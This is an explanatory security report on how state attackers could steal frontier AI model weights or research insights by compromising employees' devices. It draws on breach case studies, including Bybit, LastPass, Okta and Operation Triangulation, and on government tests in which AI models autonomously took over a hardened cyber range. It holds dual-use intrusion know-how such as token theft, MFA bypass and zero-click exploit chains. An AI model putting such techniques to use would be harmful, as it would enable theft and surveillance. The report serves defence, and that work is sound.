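# Protecting AI researchers' devices and travel against state targeting

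## How an employee's laptop or phone can lead to model weights

An outsider who takes control of an employee's laptop or phone gains a way into a company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. States have attacked the devices of people in many fields, over the internet, through hotel networks, and by handling the devices while their owners were away. They target AI companies largely because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model.

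The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect model weights. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) to run it. The weights may reveal the architecture. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its security report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that theft also poses a danger to the public, because a stolen copy can run on outside machines, beyond the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

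The weights fill terabytes of storage and normally stay in data centres. Even if an employee's laptop stores no weights, it matters because of the systems it can access.

### Devices, flaws and footholds

An endpoint is a laptop, desktop or phone that a person works on. It is a managed device if the employer controls its settings, updates and software. Many people also read work mail and chat on their own phones, which companies call BYOD ("bring your own device"), and the employer has much less control over those phones.

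The first device or account that an intruder controls is the foothold. Some intruders get one by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks an employee into opening a file or entering a password. Others exploit a flaw in the software. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when someone first exploits it, so even a fully updated device is vulnerable. An N-day is a flaw that the maker has fixed but that can still be exploited on devices without the update. A zero-click attack requires no action from the user. The flaw may lie in how the phone processes incoming messages, for example, so the owner's caution doesn't help. Private firms sell governments surveillance software that can arrive this way, such as Pegasus, which is known as commercial spyware. An attacker may also get hold of the device itself, in a hotel room or at a border, which is called a physical-access attack. RAND mentions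 a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device.

An intelligence service that already has a stock of zero-day exploits pays little extra to use one against another person, though each use carries some risk that a defender will discover the flaw. RAND thinks the common view that zero-days are too expensive to use on ordinary targets is misleading when applied to states.

### From the device to the weights

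The attacker first takes control of the device. On a laptop, the attacker's program runs with the owner's permissions, so it can read files, record typing and watch the screen. On a phone, spyware can collect messages, switch on the microphone, track the owner's location and copy the contacts. Encrypted messaging apps protect messages in transit, but the phone has to decrypt them for its owner, and the spyware can read them there.

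The intruder then looks for credentials that give access to company systems. After an employee signs in, the company's server gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the employee signed in. An intruder who copies the token can often use it on another machine to impersonate the employee without a password or second factor. An engineer's laptop may also hold keys, which are files or strings of characters that programs use to log in to code repositories and cloud accounts. A phone usually holds fewer of these credentials, but many employees use their phones to approve sign-ins, and an intruder who has both the password and the phone can approve them too.

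Companies can make these attacks harder. Anthropic lists hardware security keys, session timeouts and access rules that depend on the context of a request. If a company accepts only hardware keys, which are small devices that employees plug in or tap, controlling an employee's phone no longer helps a thief sign in. A key offers less protection against the theft of a token after sign-in, and very little against an intruder who stays on the laptop and uses the employee's open session.

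An intruder with an employee's token or key can act as that employee inside company systems, reading code and documents, following internal chat and writing to colleagues. In September 2026, for example, security researchers using Anthropic's Claude got into OpenAI employees' accounts and the company's internal code, as Uko (2026) reported in *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They opened a harmless pull request (a proposed change to the code) as proof and received a $6,500 bounty. Deutscher (2026) covered the same access in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*. The researchers wanted OpenAI to know about the access, whereas a state's operators would have had no reason to reveal it. A phone gives more limited access, through whatever work apps are on it, but it also shows whom the owner talks to and when the owner will be travelling with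 the laptop.

Most employees don't need to copy the weights, so an intruder will usually want wider privileges than the first victim has. Under RAND's scoring of attacks, running code on a random company device with no useful permissions counts as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. How much closer depends partly on which credentials other people have left exposed. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of its testers' simulated intrusions at two operators of critical infrastructure. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that at a government services body, the testers used phishing to get onto four workstations and went on to control the whole Windows network. They then found readable passwords on an administrator's workstation and cloud keys with no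 expiry date. A phone contributes little to this step directly, but its messages and contacts can show who has the access that the intruder lacks.

A company can protect model weights so that a single hijacked account is not enough to steal them. RAND notes that most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights, so staff can use an interface that resists copying. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires after a limited time. An intruder on one laptop therefore has to deceive or compromise someone else as well, and months of a team's messages, taken from a laptop or phone, would make the deception easier.

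The attacker's last step is to copy the weights out. The laptop may only issue the commands, without the data passing through it, and a phone plays almost no part in this step. The size of the weights helps the defender because large files take longer to send. One terabyte takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, aiming to make theft slow enough for someone to notice. In May 2025 the company still called this control preliminary.

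### Anthropic's six attack vectors

The same Anthropic report sets out six attack vectors, the routes and methods that the company considered when it planned its defences:

1. Compromise of employee devices, meaning laptops, phones and other endpoints, through infected files, phishing for credentials or theft of the device.
2. Supply chain attacks on the outside software, development tools and cloud providers that Anthropic relies on.
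3. Physical attacks, including break-ins at offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, and coercion of employees.
4. Compromise of cloud-hosted infrastructure, such as servers open to the internet and badly configured cloud resources.
5. Privilege escalation, in which someone with legitimate but limited access extends it to the weights or other sensitive data.
6. Exfiltration of sensitive data over the network, through compromised endpoints or through third-party services.

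Anthropic's list mentions devices three times: as the first entry, as items stolen in an office break-in, and as a channel for carrying data out. Anthropic does not present the order as a ranking. RAND's longer list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories, which extend to extortion and military takeover.

Anthropic protects its machines from compromise by letting only approved programs run on them, a measure called application allowlisting. The security standard behind these measures covered criminals, activists, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns. It did not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic or insiders whom a state has compromised. The list therefore helps identify the routes to the weights, but it does not establish whether the defences would hold against a determined intelligence service.

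### Why know-how is more exposed than weights

A competitor or a foreign state may not need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, covers the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. These insights are found in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can be conveyed by a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND's earlier study had already noted that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many more people need to know it than need access to the weights.

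The path is much shorter if the thief wants code or research discussions rather than weights. An employee's laptop may already hold a copy of the code, and their phone may hold the research team's chat. Taking these doesn't require a second person's authorisation, and a page of text is too small for a cap on outgoing traffic to stop.

A researcher's phone is a more serious target than its small part in the theft of weights would suggest, because it can be used to record conversations. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer faces a charge of secretly installing a recording device in a conference room at the company. A phone with spyware on it can also secretly record meetings, and its owner carries it into the room.

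RAND defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs at SL1 to the top operations of leading states at SL5. ISL1 to ISL5 are the equivalent levels for algorithmic insights.

### What a foothold may now be worth

Until recently, the middle of the path, from a first device to control of the network, took skilled people a lot of time. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published evidence that this is changing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes how two OpenAI models, without human help, took over the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

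The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists its protections, which include separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated endpoint protection. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. The models started on a machine with network access but no credentials for the company's domains, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168; its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in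 April 2026 became the first model to finish an easier AISI range, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. No security team watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for credentials because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services directly, although the design required them to break into outward-facing machines first. This error matters less for the question of a hijacked laptop, since an intruder who controls an employee's machine may start on the inside anyway, with the employee's credentials. The test provides little evidence about how an attacker gets the first device, and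 none about copying terabytes out unnoticed.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results are closer to what a thief could do with stolen weights than to what a member of the public can do with the models. Anyone can already download the weights of some weaker models. One of these, Kimi K3, finished the easier range in one of 10 attempts, TechInformed reported. Real attacks still look more ordinary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses that the attackers exploited.

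Breaking into a device may also be getting cheaper. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category. If such models become widely available, well-funded intelligence services will no longer be the only attackers with zero-days.

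The absence of defenders probably inflates the attacker's results more than any other condition in the AISI test. CISA's two simulated intrusions show how much difference a response can make. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, staff at one organisation took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, and the testers got further only because the exercise then continued as if the break-in had succeeded. At the other, IntelFusions reported, nobody responded, and the testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

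## Two thefts that began on an engineer's computer: Safe and LastPass

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after taking over the laptop of a developer at another company, Safe. In 2022, an intruder reached the customer backups of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, through an engineer's home computer. Neither Safe nor LastPass develops AI, but both had given a few engineers access to something very valuable, and investigators published enough about each theft to trace it from the device to the loss.

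### Safe and Bybit, February 2025

Bybit kept a large amount of Ether, a cryptocurrency, in a multi-signature wallet, which releases money only after several people approve the transfer. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that Bybit's staff gave these approvals through Safe{Wallet}, an outside company's web application. Anyone who controlled that application could control what the signers saw, without breaking into Bybit. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Sygnia, the security firm that examined the theft for Bybit, found no compromise of Bybit's own systems.

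Safe investigated its side of the theft with Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports their preliminary findings. On 4 February, the developer downloaded a software project disguised as a stock-investment simulator, and the attackers gained control of the developer's Mac. They had probably persuaded the developer to download the project. The same group had earlier asked cryptocurrency developers on the messaging app Telegram for help with a faulty project, but it is unclear whether they did so here.

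The developer was one of the very few people at Safe with extensive access to the company's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider that hosted the application. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that Safe required multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity) every 12 hours. The attackers bypassed this by stealing active session tokens, which AWS had issued after the developer passed the check. Stolen tokens soon expired, so the attackers had to fit their work around the developer's hours, which also made their activity look more like the developer's own.

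According to *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction by the security software company Elastic, the attackers tried to register their own authentication device on their first day in the account. The attempt failed, but if AWS had accepted the device, they might no longer have needed the laptop. Safe's 12-hour limit therefore kept the attackers dependent on a computer that Safe could have disconnected, but nobody noticed them for more than two weeks.

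Safe's application ran in each visitor's browser as a script that Safe stored on AWS. The attackers altered the script so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit. Bybit's signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet, according to the security consultancy NCC Group. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was one of the signers who approved it.

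| Date (2025) | What happened | Control the attackers got past |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | The attackers registered a web address for their fake stock program. | None yet |
| 4 February | The developer ran the program on a Mac laptop. | The developer's caution, and any security software on the laptop |
| 5 February | The attackers entered Safe's AWS account with the developer's session tokens. | Multi-factor authentication every 12 hours |
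| 5 February | They tried to add their own authentication device. | None: the attempt failed |
| 5–17 February | They explored the account, keeping to the developer's schedule. | Any monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| By 19 February | They changed the script on Safe's website. | Second-person checks on changes to the product |
| 21 February | Bybit's signers approved the disguised transfer, and the attackers took about 400,000 Ether. | Multi-signature approval |
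| 21 February | The attackers removed their script from the website. | None: they were hiding their tracks |

The accounts differ on when the attackers changed the script. Heise online gives 17 February. Elastic lists only traffic between Safe's cloud account and the attackers on that day, and relies on an archived copy of the website from 19 February that already contained the altered script.

It is also unclear how the attackers got past the second-person checks. Safe's chief product officer, Rahul Rumalla, said only that they had manoeuvred cleverly around the company's precautions. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which supports Safe's technology, reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the website's source code. The attackers may have changed the published copy of the script in cloud storage, where colleagues reviewing the source code would not have seen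 the change. Elastic says they may have overwritten a single file, but lists the method as unknown.

The attribution to North Korea is firm by the standards of such cases. Five days after the theft, the US government published the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), which calls the operation TraderTraitor. The notice lists the addresses that held stolen money but gives no evidence for the attribution. Mandiant did find some evidence. The intruders connected through a commercial VPN (a service that hides where a connection comes from) and used Kali Linux, an operating system designed for security testing. Mandiant had often seen the same group use that combination. Anyone can use those tools, so the combination is weak evidence by itself, but the web address in the fake program also closely matched one that another security firm had linked to North Korea.

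Safe could have used the same clues to catch the intruders. The developer worked on a Mac, but someone was using the developer's account from Kali Linux through a VPN. An access rule that tied each session to the developer's laptop would have blocked those connections, although the attackers could still have tried to work through the laptop.

### LastPass, 2022

LastPass customers keep their passwords in an encrypted "vault", which opens with a master password that the company never holds. The fullest account of the breach is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company £1,228,283. The notice is based largely on what LastPass told the regulator.

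The LastPass breach consisted of two intrusions. In the first, someone took over a software developer's company-issued MacBook, used the developer's authenticated session to enter LastPass's development systems, and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. An automatic AWS alert exposed the intrusion on 11 August 2022. Investigators never learned how the intruder got into the laptop, because the intruder had hidden the evidence and a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time.

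The stolen code included an encrypted key to the backups of the customer database. To read the backups, the intruder also needed a second key to decrypt the first, and an access key for the AWS storage. LastPass believed the backups were safe because it kept the decryption key elsewhere. In its report, quoted by MyTechDecisions, the company named only two places where anyone could obtain that key: a secured system that coordinated the backups, and a restricted set of LastPass vault folders that four engineers could open.

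The intruder targeted one of the four at home. LastPass, quoted in Computer Weekly, attributed this choice to the strong protection around its data centres. On 12 August, one day after the alert, the intruder got into the engineer's personal desktop computer through Plex, a program for streaming films and music. The engineer was running a version with a high-risk flaw that had been catalogued in 2020, so the intruder did not need a zero-day.

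The intruder then installed a keylogger, a program that records typing, and captured the engineer's master password. LastPass encouraged staff to link their personal and work vaults, so this one password opened both. The account also required a one-time code, which the intruder bypassed with a stolen cookie, a small file LastPass used to recognize trusted devices.

LastPass had replaced its AWS access keys between 16 and 18 August as a precaution. This did not help, because the intruder could open the engineer's work vault, which contained the access key. The intruder exported the vault's contents on 20 August. According to AWS logs, the intruder copied customer data from the backups between 19 August and 22 September.

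The alerts that led to the discovery came later, on 15 and 22 October, when the intruder attempted actions that the stolen account did not normally perform. LastPass had recently split from a sister business, and the alerts went to a mailing list that included only one LastPass employee. The two groups were unsure who should investigate, and LastPass's security team did not hear of the alerts until 2 November. IT Business' *Senior LastPass developer's home computer hacked* includes a statement from LastPass that the intruder's use of valid credentials had made the activity hard to distinguish from legitimate work.

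The intruder obtained the email addresses of about 1.6 million people in Britain, along with names, telephone numbers and home addresses for some of them. The intruder also copied the vaults of about 1.2 million people, but the passwords inside were still encrypted.

No one has publicly identified the attacker as a state, and a capable criminal group could have used the methods that investigators identified. The ICO had no evidence confirming that the same person or group carried out both intrusions. The case is still good evidence of how an attacker can use a home computer against an employer.

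LastPass already required remote staff to use a company laptop, a company VPN and a second factor to reach the internal network. But they could open their work vaults in a browser on any computer, and one of those vaults contained the keys to the backups.

### Okta, 2023

Okta supplies login systems to other companies. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to its customer support system and to files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser activity that customers had sent to help Okta diagnose problems, and these recordings contained session tokens. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, by Okta's chief security officer (Bradbury, 2023), reports that the intruder used the tokens to take over the sessions of five customers. Okta later found that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its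 support users (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023).

The intruder got in with the password of a service account, an account for software rather than a person. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a laptop that Okta managed, and the browser had saved the password to that profile. Okta concluded that the intruder had most likely got into the employee's personal Google account or a personal device, but did not establish which. The work laptop may never have been compromised.

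Okta took two weeks to find the downloads, although a customer had reported suspicious activity on 29 September. Its staff had searched the logs for people viewing support cases, but the intruder had gone directly to a list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry. Okta then blocked personal Google profiles in the browser on its laptops. It also began requiring its customers' administrators to sign in again when their network location changed, which makes a stolen token harder to use elsewhere.

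### Four policies for personal devices

LastPass and Okta both lost data through an overlap between an employee's private and working life. Employers have four main ways to control this overlap.

Under full management, employees may work on their own devices if the employer manages those devices like company ones. A work container is a separate, encrypted area on an employee's device for work apps and data, and the employer controls only that area. With web-only access, employees open company services in a browser and the employer installs nothing on their devices. Under a ban, employees may use only company devices for work.

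| Policy | LastPass | Safe and Okta | Privacy and convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full management | Probably stops the break-in, if the employer updates or removes Plex | Little effect on Okta's laptop, which was already managed; might protect an employee's home device | The employer may see which apps are installed and may be able to erase the device; awkward on a computer that a family shares |
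| Work container | Does not reliably stop a keylogger that controls the rest of the computer | Does not stop the theft of Safe's tokens if the developer runs the fake program inside the work area | Private apps and photos stay out of the employer's reach; employees have to switch between two areas |
| Web-only access | Stops nothing: the engineer could already open the vault this way | Leaves session tokens in the browser, where an intruder can copy them | The most private and convenient option on a personal device |
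| Ban | Stops this route, if the server refuses every personal device | Helps at Safe only if the laptop was personal; does not stop the use of a personal account on a work laptop | The employer has no software on private devices; employees carry two phones, and the employer pays for one |

Safe's part of the table is uncertain because Rumalla declined to say whether the developer's laptop was a personal or a work device, citing the employee's privacy.

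The case against web-only access is the clearest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance the ICO quotes, warns that an employer using it cannot reliably prevent data loss or have any confidence in how the device is configured. Accepting that risk for a staff canteen menu doesn't justify accepting it for a vault of keys.

Containers work better on phones than on home computers because phone operating systems separate apps more strictly, though spyware that takes over the operating system can still bypass this separation. LastPass had a similar arrangement for phones. Employees who wanted work email on their phones had to register them, and administrators could remotely erase company data from those phones, but this did not protect the engineer's desktop.

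A ban on logging in from personal devices protects a company only if its servers enforce it. The LastPass intruder opened the engineer's vault remotely with a stolen password and cookie, and a rule in a staff handbook would not have blocked that login. The server has to check that each login comes from a company device, ideally using a secret that the device's hardware does not release. With that check, the engineer would have had no reason to type the master password at home, and a thief who obtained it anyway could not have used it from another machine.

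Even an enforced ban can fail if files still move between private and company devices. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes another cryptocurrency theft in 2025, which its analysts attribute with moderate confidence to the group behind the Bybit theft. A developer downloaded a file that he or she thought was part of an open-source collaboration onto a personal device, then sent it to a work computer over AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature. Malicious code in the file ran on the work computer, and from there the attackers got into the company's cloud account and stole several million dollars. The report recommends that employers disable or restrict this kind of file sharing on company devices. The Okta case is a reason to have a similar rule about personal accounts.

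The ICO concluded that allowing access only from company devices would have significantly reduced the risk at LastPass but not eliminated it. The first LastPass intrusion did begin on a company laptop. LastPass now forbids work on personal devices and private use of company ones unless it has explicitly approved an exception, and it has stopped staff from linking their two vaults. It finished issuing company mobile devices to all employees at the end of 2024, more than two years after the breach.

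That delay suggests that a ban is hard to introduce for everyone at once. The ICO accepted that LastPass could have limited the rule to employees with access to highly confidential credentials. An AI company could also start with a limited ban, but it would need to include researchers who know valuable techniques but can't access the weights. Even a ban on BYOD for all staff doesn't cover the private phones that employees carry into meetings.

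### What carries over to an AI company

The thieves in these three cases needed only a session token, a password or a key from the first victim. Engineers at AI companies hold similar credentials. There is no public evidence in these cases that anyone has used the method to steal model weights.

The size of the weights is the most important difference. The attackers at Safe changed a script and did not need to copy out a large file, whereas someone stealing weights has to copy terabytes.

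The LastPass theft shows why this obstacle may be smaller than it appears. The intruder used the stolen keys to copy the database from AWS, so the speed of the engineer's home connection didn't matter. Slowing a thief down also helps little unless someone is monitoring the data that leaves. The copying at LastPass continued for about a month, and the company discovered it only after the intruder had tried something else. Google Cloud describes a group linked to Iran that kept access to one victim for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of its data.

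Encryption would also help an AI company less than it helped LastPass's customers. Their passwords remained protected because LastPass never had the means to decrypt them. A company that runs an AI model must decrypt the weights to use them, so at least some of its systems have to hold both the weights and the key.

Source code theft needs no such adjustment. The LastPass intruder took 14 repositories through one developer's laptop. Google Cloud reports that hackers with links to a Chinese state-sponsored group collected source code from a victim for at least 18 months before anyone detected them.

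The Bybit theft also shows how a rule requiring a second person to approve access to model weights, such as Anthropic's, could fail. Bybit required several people to approve the transfer, and they did, but they all relied on the same altered web application. An AI company could face the same problem if an intruder changed the internal tool that displays access requests. It would be safer for the second person to check the request on a separate system that the first person's account cannot modify. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic's process has this weakness.

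An AI company might also take longer than Bybit to discover its loss, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, while Bybit's money disappeared from its wallet. Similarly, LastPass did not get confirmation from AWS that the intruder had copied its customer database until 15 December 2022, almost three months after the copying ended.

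## Operation Triangulation: spyware on the phones of a security company's staff

In early 2023 the Moscow-based security company Kaspersky found spyware on its own employees' iPhones. Unlike the breaches at Safe and LastPass, which depended on something an engineer did or neglected to do, this attack did not require the employees to click or install anything. The attackers sent invisible messages through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and each phone ran their code while processing the message.

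Kaspersky (2023) named the campaign Operation Triangulation. The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* (2023) quotes the company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, as saying it affected several dozen phones belonging to top and middle managers. Analysts who find one part of such an attack often fail to get the rest, for example because the attackers' server no longer responds. Kaspersky's researchers spent months capturing every stage, so the case shows a zero-click attack from beginning to end.

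### From an invisible message to full control

iOS, the iPhone's operating system, confines each app to its own area. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces those limits, and recent iPhones also use hardware to protect the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory. An attacker therefore needs a chain of exploits to get through one barrier after another.

The Triangulation chain used four zero-days. Kaspersky researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) called it the most sophisticated they had ever seen. The table lists its stages in order. CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software flaws.

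| Stage | What happened | Zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message | The phone received an iMessage attachment and processed it without alerting the owner. | None |
| 2. First code | A flaw in an old, undocumented font instruction let the attachment run code. | CVE-2023-41990 |
| 3. Kernel | An arithmetic error in the kernel let that code read and change all of the phone's memory. | CVE-2023-32434 |
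| 4. Hardware protection | An unknown feature of the chip let the code get around the extra protection for the kernel's memory. | CVE-2023-38606 |
| 5. First check | The code removed traces of the attack and opened a hidden web page, where a script examined the phone. | None |
| 6. Safari | A flaw in Apple's browser let the page run code, which took over the kernel a second time. | CVE-2023-32435, then the flaws from stages 3 and 4 again |
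| 7. Second check | A program collected details about the phone and its owner, and deleted more traces. | None |
| 8. Implant | The attackers' server sent the spyware itself. | None |

Stage 4 puzzled the researchers most. The attackers wrote data, a destination address and a short check code to registers, which are small storage locations in the chip. The chip then placed the data directly in memory, bypassing the protection. The iPhone's software never used these registers, so studying it would not have revealed their purpose.

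The researchers first guessed that Apple or the factory had used the feature for debugging. In January 2024 the hardware expert Hector Martin recognised the check code as an error-correcting code, which suggested that the feature gave direct access to the chip's cache, its fastest memory. The attackers could have discovered the feature by experiment, but they would have had to work out which registers to use, and in what order, without instructions. They may also have learned about it from information that someone released by mistake.

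The checks in stages 5 and 7 were meant to keep the attack away from security researchers. The first drew a yellow triangle and measured how the phone displayed it, which gave the campaign its name. The second looked for signs of jailbreaking, the removal of Apple's restrictions, which is common on research phones. By the time the first check ran, the attackers had used three of their four zero-days on the phone, so the checks could hide only the Safari flaw and the spyware from researchers. A manager's ordinary phone could pass both checks, even if the manager worked for a security company.

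### What the spyware collected

Kaspersky called the implant TriangleDB. Its 24 commands let the attackers copy and delete files, see which apps the owner had installed, track the phone's location and run extra modules. Once the owner unlocked the phone, the implant could also copy the keychain, where an iPhone stores passwords, certificates and cryptographic keys.

Kaspersky found modules that took WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages, and one that recorded through the microphone, apparently for three hours by default. The attackers could set the recording to stop when the screen came on, and the module did not record if the battery was at 10% or less. Another module estimated the phone's position from the mobile network when GPS was unavailable.

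One module collected information about the owner's photos, including text the phone had recognised in them. If an AI researcher had photographed a whiteboard, the attackers could have read the words on it without downloading the picture.

Kaspersky (2023) announced the attack before it had finished analysing the spyware. It said the intruders could reach only the data on the phones, and that its products, customer data and critical processes were unaffected. Passwords from a phone's keychain can give access to other systems, so an employer in this position has to replace them before it can treat the damage as confined to the phones.

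### Why the phones showed almost nothing

The message produced no alert, and the attack deleted the attachment and the crash logs that might have recorded it. TriangleDB existed only in the phone's memory, so a restart erased it and the attackers had to send another message to reinfect the phone. If nobody restarted the phone, the spyware removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended that period. Malicious code also changed a setting to block iOS updates, so the owner might have noticed updates failing with an ordinary-looking error message.

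Kaspersky noticed the attack while monitoring the separate office Wi-Fi network it ran for mobile devices. It later reported that several phones had contacted Apple's iMessage servers, downloaded a small amount of data, then exchanged data with an unfamiliar server for less than a minute. They then connected to another unfamiliar server for longer. The suspicious traffic stopped when a phone restarted. Because the traffic was encrypted, the investigators could see this pattern but could not extract the malware.

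The investigators collected the phones, but the available forensic software could not copy the full contents of recent models. They made ordinary backups instead and built a timeline from the records in them. The timeline showed that a program called BackupAgent had been using data, although Apple had retired it years earlier. Just before that, folders for message attachments had changed, yet they were empty.

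To capture the attack, the investigators routed the traffic of several targeted phones through their own server and waited for the attackers to attack again. The investigators slightly damaged the attachment on its way to a phone. The phone could not open it, so the exploit never ran and never deleted the key that decrypted the file. With the key, the investigators could read the attachment and work through the remaining stages.

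The oldest infection Kaspersky found dated from 2019, and the campaign was still running in June 2023. Some of the code may be much older, because certain modules could handle versions of iOS earlier than 8.0, which were common before 2015. Other parts of the code suggest that the attackers also had a version for Macs, although Kaspersky had found none infected.

### Who was responsible

On 1 June 2023, a few hours before Kaspersky published its findings, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) accused US intelligence of hacking phones, RFE/RL reported. The FSB said the attackers had infected several thousand phones, including some registered to the embassies of NATO countries, Israel, Syria and China. It also alleged that Apple was working with the US National Security Agency (NSA).

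Apple said it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor into its products and never would. According to Fortune (2023), Apple did not comment on whether anyone had broken into iPhones in Russia. The NSA declined to comment.

Kaspersky did not attribute the attack to any state. The Record reported that the company first said it could not confirm a link between its findings and the FSB's, then pointed out an hour later that Russia's computer security agency had reported the same technical indicators in both. One of Kaspersky's senior researchers also said the findings were related. Both probably describe the same campaign, but that does not identify the attacker. MITRE, a US organisation that catalogues attack methods, lists those responsible as "unidentified".

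The cost of four zero-days and the length of the campaign suggest a state, or a firm that sells to states. The FSB's list of embassies, if accurate, also suggests an intelligence service, but the FSB published no evidence for the list or for its claim about Apple. The attackers could have learned of the hidden chip feature from inside Apple without the company's consent, or from outside the company. Oleg Shakirov, a Moscow-based policy analyst, said in CyberScoop's *Russian government accuses Apple of colluding with NSA in iPhone spy operation* that the FSB was under little pressure to prove its case, and that the accusation could help justify restrictions on iPhones in government.

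The US government calls Kaspersky a security threat and has barred its products from federal agencies, while Kaspersky says it is independent of the Russian state. Its technical findings have outside support, because Apple fixed the flaws it reported and Google later found exploits for two of them in another set of attack tools.

### Coruna: the same exploit in criminal hands

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes those tools, an exploit kit that checks which iPhone is visiting a web page and chooses a suitable attack. The kit contains 23 exploits, arranged in five complete chains for iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. Unlike Triangulation, which used an invisible iMessage, it requires the victim to open a web page but do nothing more.

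In February 2025, Google saw a customer of a commercial surveillance company using parts of the kit against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites to attack iPhone users in any location, mainly to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit changed hands, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

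Kaspersky's *Coruna* compared the code and showed that one of the Coruna kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used against Kaspersky's staff, and that the other four are built on the same framework. Two of the kit's exploits use the kernel flaw and the hardware feature from Triangulation, but this overlap alone would not prove a connection, because the details were public by then and other researchers had written their own exploits from them.

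The updated code checks for Apple processors released in autumn 2023 and for a version of iOS from that December. Someone with the original source code was therefore still developing it six months after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. Two of the other kernel exploits also date from after the discovery. Kaspersky's reports led Apple to fix the flaws, but the developers kept their framework and added exploits for new ones.

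None of this shows who attacked Kaspersky. The developers may have had several customers, or someone may have stolen or resold their work. Google found that native English speakers had written comments in the code, but this doesn't show who paid them.

By late 2026, criminals were using Coruna on a large scale, along with DarkSword, a newer kit for iOS 18.4 to 18.7. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) traced one operation that bought online advertisements leading to pages that attacked visitors' iPhones. It had used more than 480 advertising domains since May and targeted people in over 47 countries. In a separate attack on 16 November, hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations delivered the same two kits, so avoiding suspicious sites would not have been enough.

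The mobile security firm iVerify attributes about three-quarters of the infections it detected to criminals using these kits. *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the phones in the criminal attacks belonged to ordinary employees rather than senior executives. iVerify found 0.7 infections per 1,000 in its corporate sample and 1.07 per 1,000 checks among consumers. It estimates that a company with 61,000 employees would have 65 infections a year, but that figure matches the consumer rate; the corporate rate would give about 43. The firm sells phone security and did not disclose how many devices it checked, so its figures are rough at best.

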